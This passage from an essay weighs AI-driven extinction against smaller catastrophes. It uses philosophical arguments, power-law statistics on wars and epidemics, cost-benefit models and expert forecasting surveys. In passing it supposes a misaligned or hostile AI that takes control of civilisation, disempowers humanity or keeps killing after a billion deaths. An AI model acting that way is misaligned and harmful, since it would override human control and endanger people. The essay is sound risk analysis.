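Thorstad finds the case for a short dangerous period weak. Ord hopes, for example, that humanity will become wiser and more united. Thorstad replies that uniting a country that has 5% of the world's people with the rest would give its government only twenty times as many people to care about, or about six times as many for India or China. He thinks the risk would have to fall much further than that could explain, and that new technology may well bring new dangers.

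In a footnote, however, he sets aside the possibility that AI will end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under the control of something able to manage every other risk. People who expect this can accept his mathematics but reject his conclusion. They would have to show that such control is likely and also that it would be good, because a single system permanently in control of civilisation sounds a lot like disempowerment.

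### Is there a line to cross?

Cremer and Kemp object to the whole category of existential catastrophe. Bostrom's early definition includes both a nuclear war that kills everyone and a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress. Cremer and Kemp consider this the judgment of a small group with unusual values. Ord tries to stay neutral by leaving later generations to decide what humanity's potential is, but that makes it hard to tell now what threatens that potential. Cremer and Kemp also ask how severe and how permanent a loss has to be, and call the line between existential and other catastrophic risks "hazy and arbitrary". They want researchers to study the causes of catastrophe and extinction separately from the question of how bad each would be.

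Most of this criticism does not apply to extinction. Cremer and Kemp accept that most people would agree to avoid extinction, and that universal threats of extinction are easier to identify than universal threats to humanity's potential. The criticism applies more to permanent disempowerment, because people who disagree about what makes a good future will disagree about which futures count as ruined.

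A further objection is that no particular number of deaths seems to separate existential disasters from others. If a disaster that kills 99% of people is not existential, one more death can hardly make it so, and neither can the next. There may therefore be no real difference between the two.

For extinction this is wrong as a matter of fact, since either somebody is alive or nobody is. (Greaves would make an exception if equally intelligent and sentient successors replaced humans, which could become a bitter dispute if the successors were AI systems.) But most of the loss depends on r, which presumably falls with the number of survivors, and not on whether anyone is left alive. r might be high for 83 million people and doubtful for 8,300. It is zero for ten people who are all too old to have children, so all of V is lost even though humanity is not yet extinct. "Nearly everyone" therefore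 covers some disasters far less bad than extinction and others almost exactly as bad.

No one could even observe the point at which a collapse becomes unrecoverable or disempowerment becomes permanent. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that has used AI to make itself impossible to overthrow, but only its inner circle knows this. Everyone else still reasonably hopes for a successful revolution. She also accepts that how large a loss must be to count as an existential catastrophe is somewhat arbitrary, because she thinks a vague concept should have a vague definition. The threshold could be 90% of the future's expected value, or 50%.

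A vague boundary can still matter a great deal. No single catch makes a healthy fish stock unable to recover, but a fleet that fishes well past the point where the stock can recover does far more harm than one that stops well short of it. Lawmakers' 50-casualty threshold is similarly arbitrary, since the 51st injury is no worse than the 50th.

A vague boundary can't support a rule that gives absolute priority to one side of it. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a world government that would remove a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism but permanently make the future 5% less valuable. Under Maxipok, this government would be worth accepting, because losing 5% is not an existential catastrophe. Yet a 99% chance of the full future is worth more than a certainty of 95% of it. Bostrom conceded that the concept of existential risk is less useful if likely futures range smoothly from very bad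 to very good. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that they probably do, partly because groups with different values may divide the resources of the future. The example shows that large losses short of existential catastrophe also deserve weight, but it gives no reason to think that losing everything is less bad than Parfit believed.

### When the probabilities differ

People choosing between targets have to combine these moral views with probabilities. Suppose the alternative to extinction is a catastrophe that kills 10 million people and leaves the rest of the future unchanged. Again ignoring the time needed for rebuilding, the views compare as follows:

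| View | Extinction compared with 10 million deaths | Extinction compared with the 99% war, as r goes from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Only people now alive count | 830 times as bad | 1.01 times, whatever r is |
| Future lives count, with a 1% yearly discount | 2,100 times | 1 to 2.6 times |
| Future lives count fully, with a 20% risk every century | 6,000 times | 1 to 7 times |
| Future lives count fully, and V is 10^16 | 1 billion times | 1 to 1.2 million times |

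If the smaller catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening, extinction is the larger expected loss once its probability exceeds about 0.012% for someone who counts only people now alive, or one in ten billion for someone who accepts Bostrom's figure. Between those two probabilities, the ranking depends on which moral view one holds. Above 0.012%, all four views rank extinction first, and Hubinger's 10% estimate is far above that. Someone who accepts an estimate like his and still wants to target the smaller catastrophe needs a different argument, for instance that work on it achieves much more for the same money.

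Another worry, which Thorstad mentions, is that it is fanatical to let tiny chances of enormous gains outweigh everything else. Many people would hesitate to neglect 10 million likely deaths for a chance of about one in ten billion at such a gain. One way to avoid this problem is to limit the value of the future, as in the example of the hundred billion happy people.

The last column matters for measures that would save only a remnant, such as shelters stocked for decades. Someone who counts only people now alive should value saving the last 1% at 83 million lives, while someone who thinks V is 10^16 and r is 0.9 should value it at nine quadrillion lives.

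The views differ most on a catastrophe in which humanity is disempowered but nobody is killed and people remain comfortable. Someone who cares only about people now alive may consider this less bad than 10 million deaths, while Bostrom and Ord would count it as an existential catastrophe if it permanently destroyed most of humanity's potential.

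## What disaster statistics and cost-benefit analysis say about where to put effort

Someone who counts only deaths can compare the two targets by how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger. If disasters that kill ten times as many people are only three times rarer, most expected deaths come from the largest ones, but if they are thirty times rarer, most come from the smallest.

### Expected deaths at each size

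Statisticians often describe the sizes of wars and epidemics with a power law. Above some minimum size m, the probability that a disaster kills more than x people is

P(X > x) = (m/x)^a

The tail exponent a measures how quickly disasters become rarer as the death toll rises. With m = 1,000 and a = 0.5, about 32% of disasters kill more than 10,000 people and 10% kill more than 100,000. With a = 1.5, the figures are about 3% and 0.1%.

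Now divide the scale into bands that each cover a tenfold range, such as 1,000 to 10,000 deaths and 10,000 to 100,000. Moving up one band makes disasters 10^a times rarer but ten times deadlier, so expected deaths change by a factor of 10/10^a, or 10^(1−a). Calculus gives the same answer. The probability density is a·m^a·x^(−a−1), and multiplying it by x and integrating from L to 10L gives the band's expected deaths:

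a·m^a·L^(1−a)·(10^(1−a) − 1)/(1 − a)

Replacing L with 10L multiplies this by 10^(1−a). (If a is exactly 1, the integral is m·ln 10 for every band.)

Eight such bands stretch from 83 deaths to 8.3 billion. If the power law held over the whole range and stopped there, expected deaths would divide as follows:

| a | Each band compared with the one below | Share from disasters killing 83 to 83,000 | Share from disasters killing 830 million to 8.3 billion |
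|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 0.3% | 68% |
| 1 | The same | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| 1.5 | 0.32 times | 97% | 0.02% |

An exponent well below 1 is therefore a reason to focus on enormous disasters, and one well above 1 is a reason to focus on those near the lawmakers' threshold of 50. Neither is a reason to focus on extinction in particular, because the top band begins at a tenth of humanity.

### Exponents for wars, epidemics and attacks

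*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) summarises Clauset's 2018 analysis of the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. A power law fits the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. The exponent of the probability density is 1.53, give or take 0.07, and the tail exponent a is always one less, so it is 0.53 here. The median war killed 7,900 soldiers and the Second World War killed 16.6 million, according to *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025).

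Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, used a longer and rougher record of 565 conflicts since the year 1, including civil wars and killings by dictatorships. They fitted the 331 conflicts with more than 25,000 casualties and found an a of about 0.67, with a one-standard-error range of roughly 0.62 to 0.73. Ancient death tolls are unreliable. The An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China, for example, may have killed 13 million people, or perhaps a tenth of that. Cirillo and Taleb therefore repeated the fit 100,000 times with up to a tenth of the large conflicts removed at random, and a stayed below 1 in more than 99% of cases.

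For epidemics, *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) covers 395 outbreaks from 1600 to 1945, only 182 of which have usable death counts. It reports an a of 0.71, and random errors of up to 50% in the historical figures did not change the general pattern. But it measures intensity, meaning deaths per year as a share of the world's population, rather than total deaths, so the band calculation carries over to total deaths only if intense epidemics last about as long as mild ones.

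| Events | Tail exponent a | Each band compared with the one below |
|---|---|---|
| Wars between states (Clauset) | 0.53 | 3.0 times |
| Armed conflicts of all kinds (Cirillo and Taleb) | 0.67 | 2.2 times |
| Epidemics, by intensity (Marani and colleagues) | 0.71 | 1.9 times |
| Terrorist attacks | 1.5 | 0.32 times |

The last row reverses the conclusion. It comes from *Hypothetical Control of Fatal Quarrel Variability*, which cites a density exponent of 2.5 for global terrorism. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) found roughly the same exponent for single events within wars, while whole wars have an a of 0.5 to 0.7. Data on the same fighting can therefore support either target, depending on whether a researcher counts the whole war or each clash as one disaster.

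This matters for AI because people disagree about which of these events an AI catastrophe would resemble. If models mostly help small groups carry out familiar kinds of attack, terrorism is the natural comparison, and most of the expected deaths come from the smaller attacks. The record of epidemics is more relevant if models help someone release a contagious disease, in which case the largest outbreaks account for most of the expected deaths. An AI takeover would not resemble either terrorism or an epidemic.

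### Extending the curve to everyone

No war or epidemic on record has killed 830 million people, so anything these curves imply about the top band is extrapolation. Clauset's fit, taken literally, gives each new war about a 1 in 3,000 chance of causing more than 8.3 billion battle deaths. With a new war every 1.91 years on average, the chance is about 1.7% per century. Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile* reports Clauset's own estimate that the median wait for a war with a billion battle deaths is 1,339 years, with a 5% chance of one within 400 years. Marani and colleagues estimated that a pandemic killing most of humanity would now occur on average at least once every 12,000 years, if a vaccine took a year to arrive. Such a pandemic would have to be nearly 90 times as intense as the 1918 influenza.

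Other curves also fit the middle of the record but imply very different probabilities for the most extreme events. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, an analysis on an online forum, fitted many distributions to past conflict deaths, and the median annual probability of extinction across the best fits was zero. A critic of an earlier analysis, *Can a war cause human extinction?*, thought its estimate was so small that something must be wrong with it, but conceded that their own power-law estimates had been too high because they had ignored other models. Estimates of 1.7% a century and zero are too far apart to help set a budget.

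A disaster also cannot kill more people than exist. When a is 1 or less, an unlimited power law has an infinite average, which is impossible for a death toll, so the curve has to depart from the power law before it reaches the world's population. Extinction's share of expected deaths depends heavily on how it does so. Suppose a is 0.5. If the curve stops at 8.3 billion, as in the first table, the chance of killing exactly everyone is zero. If instead every disaster that the formula makes larger than 8.3 billion counts as an extinction, extinction accounts for about half of all expected deaths.

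Cirillo and Taleb stretched the scale of death tolls so that the world's population corresponds to infinity, fitted an unlimited curve to the stretched data and then converted back. The stretching barely changes the figures for ordinary wars but greatly increases those near the limit. Killing all but one of the 7.2 billion people alive in 2015, for example, corresponds to about 23 times the world's population on the stretched scale. The method gives a finite average death toll, about twice the plain average of the recorded conflicts above their threshold. But the stretching is a mathematical way to handle the limit and contains no information about whether islanders or people in bunkers would survive. The data don't show this either, because no conflict in the record killed more than 19% of humanity.

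Even a perfect curve for wars would be of little use for predicting AI catastrophes, because its exponent depends on how wars grow. Clauset and colleagues found that wars become large mainly by escalating, and that deaths in a war can rise tenfold or even a hundredfold from one year to the next. Very large civil wars tend to calm down, while wars between states carry a persistent risk of further escalation. Since even these two kinds of war differ, there is little reason to expect a misaligned AI system to follow either pattern. Marani and colleagues left out every epidemic after 1945, partly because vaccines and treatments had changed how epidemics end. AI could change how disasters unfold just as much, for better or worse, and there is no series of AI catastrophes from which to estimate a new exponent.

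The disaster record also contains no human extinctions, but it would contain none even if extinction had been likely, because only survivors could have written it.

### Putting a price on risk

Cost-benefit analysis measures how much people would pay to make disasters less likely, and takes the probabilities of those disasters from other sources. Its main tool is the value of a statistical life. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $11.8 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The value of a statistical life is then $11.8 million, which is the main figure the US Department of Transportation used for 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. Economists estimate these values by asking people what they would pay to reduce a risk, or by observing what they pay for smoke alarms and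 how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, applied cost-benefit analysis to disasters that kill at least five billion people. They took most of their probabilities from Ord, who estimates the chances over the next hundred years at 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these give about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade. On these estimates, an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a disaster within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

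They then proposed a package of measures, including vaccine prototypes, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. They expected it to cost less than $400 billion over the decade and to lower the probability of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The rest is arithmetic:

- A catastrophe kills at least five of every nine people, so the package saves about 181,500 of 330 million American lives in expectation.
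- At $7 million each, the lowest official value, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the whole benefit arrives after ten years and the government discounts it by 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, so the package is worth roughly $517 billion to them alone. Shulman and Thornley consider a 0.5 percentage point reduction in risk more realistic. With that figure and less cautious assumptions about the value of a life and the discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the costs. These benefits don't depend on the disputed value of future generations, and they exclude the lives of foreigners.

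On the cautious values, the package breaks even if it lowers the risk by only about 0.06 percentage points, but there is no evidence that it would do so. Shulman and Thornley say it seems plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in one in a thousand imagined worlds like ours. AI safety and governance makes up at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in costs they itemise, although AI accounts for more than half of the risk they add up.

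### Jones's estimate for AI alone

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) examines what share of its income a society should spend on this danger. It starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of dying is worth $100,000, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

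In Jones's model, people choose between consuming their income and spending an amount x on safety before a single moment of danger. The probability that everyone dies is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)·δ₀ + φ·δ₀·e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything to reduce it, φ is the fraction of that risk that spending could ever remove, and α is how effective the spending is. In his main case, Jones sets δ₀ at 1% and φ at one half, assumes the danger comes after ten years, and gives no weight to future generations. He sets α so that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk.

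The best policy in this case is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Giving some weight to one future generation of the same size raises the share to 29.5%. Because the inputs are uncertain, Jones also ran ten million simulations with randomly chosen values, including risks from 0 to 2%. The best share averaged 8.1%. In 65% of the runs, the best policy was to spend at least 1% of GDP, and in 33% it was to spend nothing, usually because the risk was low and the money ineffective. These figures come from the March 2025 version, and the published chapter also concludes that spending at least 1% a year is justified in most scenarios.

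Jones's main result is hard to reconcile with the value he assigns to a life. With GDP at $85,000 per person, spending 15.8% of it for ten years costs about $134,000 per person, while lowering the risk of death by a third of a percentage point is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The cause appears to be a mismatch of units, since the model values a life at 180 times one year's consumption but weighs it against spending from ten years' income. Calculated directly from his main assumptions, even the first dollar would return only about 40 cents, and spending would start to pay only if the initial risk were above roughly 2.5%. Many people believe the risk is that high, but the case for spending then depends on their estimate of the risk as well as on the value of life.

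### Invented probabilities and unknown effects

In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (2025), Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, praised Jones for tackling the question despite the lack of data but doubted several of the inputs. For example, expert estimates of the risk may depend on how a survey words its questions. Shulman and Thornley admit that their AI figures are the most speculative of the three, but argue that a probability often needs only to exceed some low value for their conclusions to hold. That is a fair argument for their package as a whole. But Jones's results still rest on a guess, even after millions of simulations, because someone had to choose the range from 0 to 2%.

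The effect of spending is even less certain than the risk. In Jones's main case, $400 billion would lower the risk by about 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley assume that the same sum would achieve a reduction of at least 0.1 points, which is at least 20 times as large. At Jones's rate, their package would fail their own test even with the generous values. Their figure covers three dangers, and the first few billions may well achieve far more than Jones's formula implies, since governments have done so little. Still, the effect of spending is the most important number in both analyses, and neither derived it from a study of what any safety measure achieves.

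Lashkari also questioned whether safety spending is separate from AI development. Most proposals for reducing the risk would affect the pace or direction of development, so their main drawback may be delayed benefits rather than the money spent. A society that dislikes acting on unknown probabilities might also plan for the worst plausible case. It could then spend more if that case is a high risk, or less if money can't reduce the risk.

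### How much the choice of target still matters

Both analyses treat extinction as a risk to each living person. On this view, a 1% chance that everyone dies is just as bad as a 2% chance that half of humanity dies, because each person's chance of dying is 1% either way. Jones's definition of existential risk includes someone using AI to design a lethal virus, and his equations would be the same for that virus as for a rogue superintelligence. Lashkari asked whether extinction is only the death of every individual. Anyone who thinks it is worse than that will want to spend more than these calculations support.

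Shulman and Thornley argue that spending beyond what an ordinary cost-benefit test justifies would reduce existential risk only a little further. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The total risk is 1%. Safer research that halves the first probability lowers the total by 0.5 percentage points. But if better monitoring has already halved the second, the same research lowers the total by only 0.25 points. They expect the cheapest and most effective measures to pass the cost-benefit test, so adding the more expensive ones would reduce the risk by less. In their view, a government that cared only about its living citizens would therefore reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that gave enormous weight to the future.

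The cost-benefit case is most convincing for pandemics. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. The pandemic measures in the proposed package cost less than that, so the risk of another Covid-19 is enough to justify them, and any protection against extinction comes at no extra cost.

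They have no equivalent calculation for AI. They place AI safety work among the measures that serve both goals, though they call its position on their chart provisional. Because their threshold is five billion deaths, they leave open whether work against a takeover would also prevent an attack that kills 60 people or 60,000. They acknowledge that the two goals sometimes lead to different priorities. Ord put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5% but the existential risk from nuclear war at only 0.1%, so someone focused on extinction would move money from nuclear risks to AI and pandemics. Refuges stocked to rebuild civilisation would save too few living people to pass the cost-benefit test, unless voters chose to pay for them out of concern for the future. A contribution of $5 per American would raise $1.65 billion a year.

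Neither analysis includes a monetary value for disempowerment that kills nobody. Someone could add one for the loss of self-government, but no purchases show what people would pay to regain control of the future, the way smoke alarm sales show what they will pay for fire safety.

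## Forecasts and surveys of how likely each level of harm is

Jones needed a probability of catastrophe for his calculations, and so did Shulman and Thornley. Nobody can calculate one for AI, so researchers ask people for their estimates. Most surveys cover a single level of harm. Those that cover several are more useful for choosing a target, because they show how much more likely people think the smaller disasters are.

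### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, 169 experts and superforecasters took part. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly on short-term questions about politics and economics. Participants worked in teams, explained their reasoning in writing, and could change their forecasts after reading other people's.

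The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. That would be about 830 million people today. Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people remained alive. A quick extinction would also count as a catastrophe, so the first probability normally includes the second. The median forecasts for AI were:

| Group and outcome | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
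|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters, extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Ratio | 100 | 24 | 5.6 |
| AI experts, catastrophe | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI experts, extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Ratio | 18 | 4.5 | 4 |

The 2100 figures imply that between one in six and one in four AI catastrophes would end in extinction, though a ratio of two medians is only a rough guide to what any one person believed. For nuclear weapons, the superforecasters gave 4% for a catastrophe and 0.074% for extinction, a ratio of one in 54. For engineered pathogens, the ratio was one in 80. Forecasters evidently thought that an AI catastrophe would be much harder to survive than the others, perhaps because a hostile AI system could keep attacking after the first billion deaths. Those who doubted this pointed to the millions of people in remote places,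 whom a system would have little reason to hunt down given the effort required.

Forecasts for 2100 could not be checked in time to reward the best forecasters, so the institute rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. The fifth of superforecasters who did this best gave 1.82% for catastrophe, not far below the whole group, but only 0.088% for extinction, a ratio of catastrophe to extinction of about 21. The five best experts had a ratio of about 13. Nobody knows whether people who are good at predicting their colleagues' opinions are also good at predicting such events, so it is unclear whether the higher ratios deserve more trust. Superforecasters did better than experts mainly because they were good at predicting one another.

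The two groups argued for four months, and Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, reported that neither materially changed the other's views. Part of the disagreement was over whether very capable AI would arrive at all. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters who had put AI extinction at 0.225% gave a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100 if AI that could replace human labour arrived by 2070. Experts went from 2% to 6%. (The second question covered extinction from any cause, so some of the increase may come from other dangers.)

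Despite this disagreement, both groups gave AI the largest share when Hadshar's colleagues asked them how to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks. The superforecasters did so even though they thought a nuclear catastrophe was nearly twice as likely as one from AI. Their low estimate of the probability of extinction didn't make AI a low priority for them, possibly because they thought work on AI risk had been underfunded.

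### Smaller disasters

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2025, covers a much smaller disaster than even the tournament's lower threshold. It reports forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters on the risk of an epidemic that people cause, deliberately or by accident, and that kills more than 100,000. The median expert put the risk of such an epidemic in 2028 at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI models could match the best team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. At a constant rate over ten years, the chance would be 3% in the first case and 14% in the second.

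Most participants expected models to reach that level only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already reached it by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers meant that the risk was five times what they thought it was, although someone who learns that a model has passed a test early may decide that the test was less important than it seemed. Forecasters later saw the results of a laboratory trial that measured how much language models help people with practical biology. Most of them then slightly lowered their estimates for 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

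The experts also thought the added risk was largely avoidable. They put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. For the same AI capability, their estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against users who try to bypass safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

The most recent figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which repeatedly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its ninth wave, from May and June 2026, covered two very different levels of harm. At one level, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would drive an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. The death threshold is close to the one in California's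 law, but the damage threshold is a hundred times higher.

If such an event happens at all, experts gave even odds that it would come by 2035 and a one in four chance that it would come by 2031. Allowing for the chance that it never happens, the probability is roughly 31% by 2035 and 15% by 2031. Forecasters most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. They mentioned people deliberately using AI as a weapon less often. Safeguards against terrorists do little to prevent infrastructure errors, such as a mistake in the control system of a power grid.

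For the death of a tenth of humanity, the panel gave separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress:

| Median expert forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress: AI is a capable assistant in 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress: AI matches or beats the best people at mental and physical tasks in 2030 | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The smaller disaster is therefore 12 to 62 times as likely as the larger one by 2050, depending on how fast AI improves. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity. In the rapid scenario, experts also gave about a 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040, which would still be far from permanent disempowerment.

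Saeri and colleagues obtained much higher numbers. Their experts gave a 21% chance that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks would cause catastrophic harm by 2030, defined as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or a comparable intangible harm. The panel gave only 15% for 50 deaths or the same financial loss, with a deadline one year later, even though the 21% covers just one of 24 kinds of risk. Both estimates could be right only if intangible harms account for much of the 21%.

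Differences in method probably explain much of the gap. Saeri and colleagues report averages, which a few very high answers can raise a lot, whereas the panel reports medians. The experts in the Saeri study also rated only the risks they knew about, and people who study a danger may be more worried about it than others. Saeri and colleagues warn that their figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. On their scale, experts gave even false information a 12.8% chance of causing a catastrophe, which probably reflects damage to institutions more than a million deaths.

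### Extinction and disempowerment in one question

The figure that people quote most often for expert opinion on extinction is 5%. It comes from a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at six leading AI venues. 2,778 of them replied, about 15%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives the results for three versions of the question, each of which went to different respondents at random:

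| What respondents gave a probability for | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same outcome, caused by people's inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same outcome as in the first version, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The second version is narrower than the first, because failure to control AI is only one way AI could cause such an outcome. It therefore can't be more likely, but respondents' median estimate for it was twice as high. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. Rounding to 5% or 10% also exaggerates the gap between the medians, since the means differ much less.

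Research connected with the 2022 tournament found a much larger effect. College graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a million times lower when researchers first showed them examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that this effect is unlikely to explain her results. She says someone who believes the chance is one in a million but feels obliged to enter a whole percentage would write 0 or 1, not 5. She also points out that AI researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher numbers. Both are good reasons to doubt that people who answer 5% really believe the chance is one in a million, but they don't show that 5% is accurate.

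Combining extinction with disempowerment is a greater problem for the choice of target. Grace combined them to include any outcome that would effectively end humanity. She concedes that the answers don't show how much of the 5% is literal extinction, and says there is some evidence that the fraction is low. Multiplying 5% by the world's population of 8.3 billion therefore doesn't give expected deaths. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who regretted taking part, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey asked about extinction without saying how it would happen. This left respondents free to imagine anything from an engineered plague to a gradual loss of influence.

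### The 3% who worry most about extinction

In April 2026 *Nature* reported a survey in which only about 3% of AI scientists named extinction as their greatest worry. This seems to contradict the 5%, and some people have taken it as evidence that the experts are not concerned. The survey, published in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), was sent in June and July 2024 to 99,516 people who had written AI papers, so the answers were almost two years old when *Nature* reported them.

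One open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", received answers from 3,718 people. The team sorted the answers by hand into about 50 categories, with up to three categories per answer. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9% and misinformation at 8.8%. Existential risk, which covered any catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI and not only extinction, accounted for 3.4%, or about 126 people. Alignment and control accounted for 4.0%, and disempowerment for 1.0%. Together, these three categories cover at most 8.4% of answers, less than malicious use alone.

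Karanam, who did most of the sorting, cautions in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI.

The two surveys are compatible because a person can have many worries but name only one as the greatest. Even if every respondent thought AI had a 5% chance of ending humanity, 97% of them could still have named something else. Someone who puts their chance of dying in the next ten years at 5% may well worry more about losing their job, because that is likelier and they can do something about it. People asked for the probability of extinction will also give a number even if they have barely considered it. In Grace's survey, those who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median answer as everyone else, 5%.

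Saeri and colleagues found a similar gap within a single study. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth among their experts' main concerns for the next five years but twentieth by expected severity.

O'Donovan and colleagues go too far when they conclude that policymakers should work on present concerns "rather than speculating" about future ones. Their question measured which dangers researchers think about, so a low rank for extinction doesn't mean that researchers consider it unlikely. But the 5% figure doesn't show that researchers want to organise their field around extinction risk either. In the AI Impacts survey, 70% wanted society to prioritise safety research more, yet most did not think working on alignment was more valuable than working on other problems in AI.

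Neither sample is ideal, since both surveys relied on volunteers. Grace notes that only 4% of the people O'Donovan and colleagues contacted ended up in their results. She thinks it unlikely that the 5% figure in her own survey came from worried researchers being more likely to take part, because her invitation did not mention risk and few people dropped out after seeing the questions.

### Forecasting an event that has never happened

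If AI has not caused extinction by 2100, that will not show whether 0.38% or 3% was the better estimate, because both put the chance of avoiding it at 97% or more. If it has, nobody will be left to compare them. The only available test is how accurate forecasters have been on other questions, and that evidence is mixed so far.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examined 38 resolved questions from the 2022 tournament. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Experts had given a 21.4% chance to the result that AI achieved on a well-known mathematics test, and superforecasters had given it 9.3%. This is a reason to distrust the superforecasters' low estimates where they depend on slow AI progress. But superforecasters predicted the results of the laboratory trial of AI help with practical biology more accurately than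 specialists in biosecurity or virology did. Experts may be better at judging what AI will be able to do, while superforecasters may be better at judging how much difference it will make to people. Two tests are too few to be sure, and neither covers how a dangerous AI ability would lead to millions of deaths.

More discussion has not produced agreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, about 170 times the sceptics' 0.12%. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is closer to the worried group's but covers a much shorter period.

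These numbers are still useful for showing that more than a few eccentrics take extinction seriously, and for identifying the beliefs that separate worried people from sceptics, such as how soon they expect very capable AI. The most useful forecasts are conditional ones, such as the risk of an epidemic with and without safeguards, because someone who misjudges the absolute level of risk can still be right about what would lower it.

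### How the ratio changes expected deaths

Suppose that, as the tournament's AI experts believed, there is a 12% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, including a 3% chance of extinction. Suppose also that every catastrophe short of extinction kills exactly a tenth of the 8.3 billion people now alive. The expected deaths are then:

- from catastrophes short of extinction: 9% × 830 million = 75 million;
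- from extinction: 3% × 8.3 billion = 249 million.

Extinction accounts for 77% of the total, although it is only a quarter of the probability. If the probability of catastrophe stays at 12% but AI catastrophes are as survivable as the superforecasters thought nuclear ones were, one in 54 ends in extinction. The figure for catastrophes short of extinction then rises to 98 million, and the figure for extinction falls to 18 million, or 16% of the total.

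| Forecast | Ratio of catastrophe to extinction | Expected deaths short of extinction | Expected deaths from extinction | Extinction's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, by 2100 | 4 | 75 million | 249 million | 77% |
| The same 12%, with the nuclear ratio | 54 | 98 million | 18 million | 16% |
| Superforecasters, by 2100 | 5.6 | 15 million | 32 million | 68% |
| Superforecasters, by 2050 | 24 | 6 million | 2.5 million | 30% |

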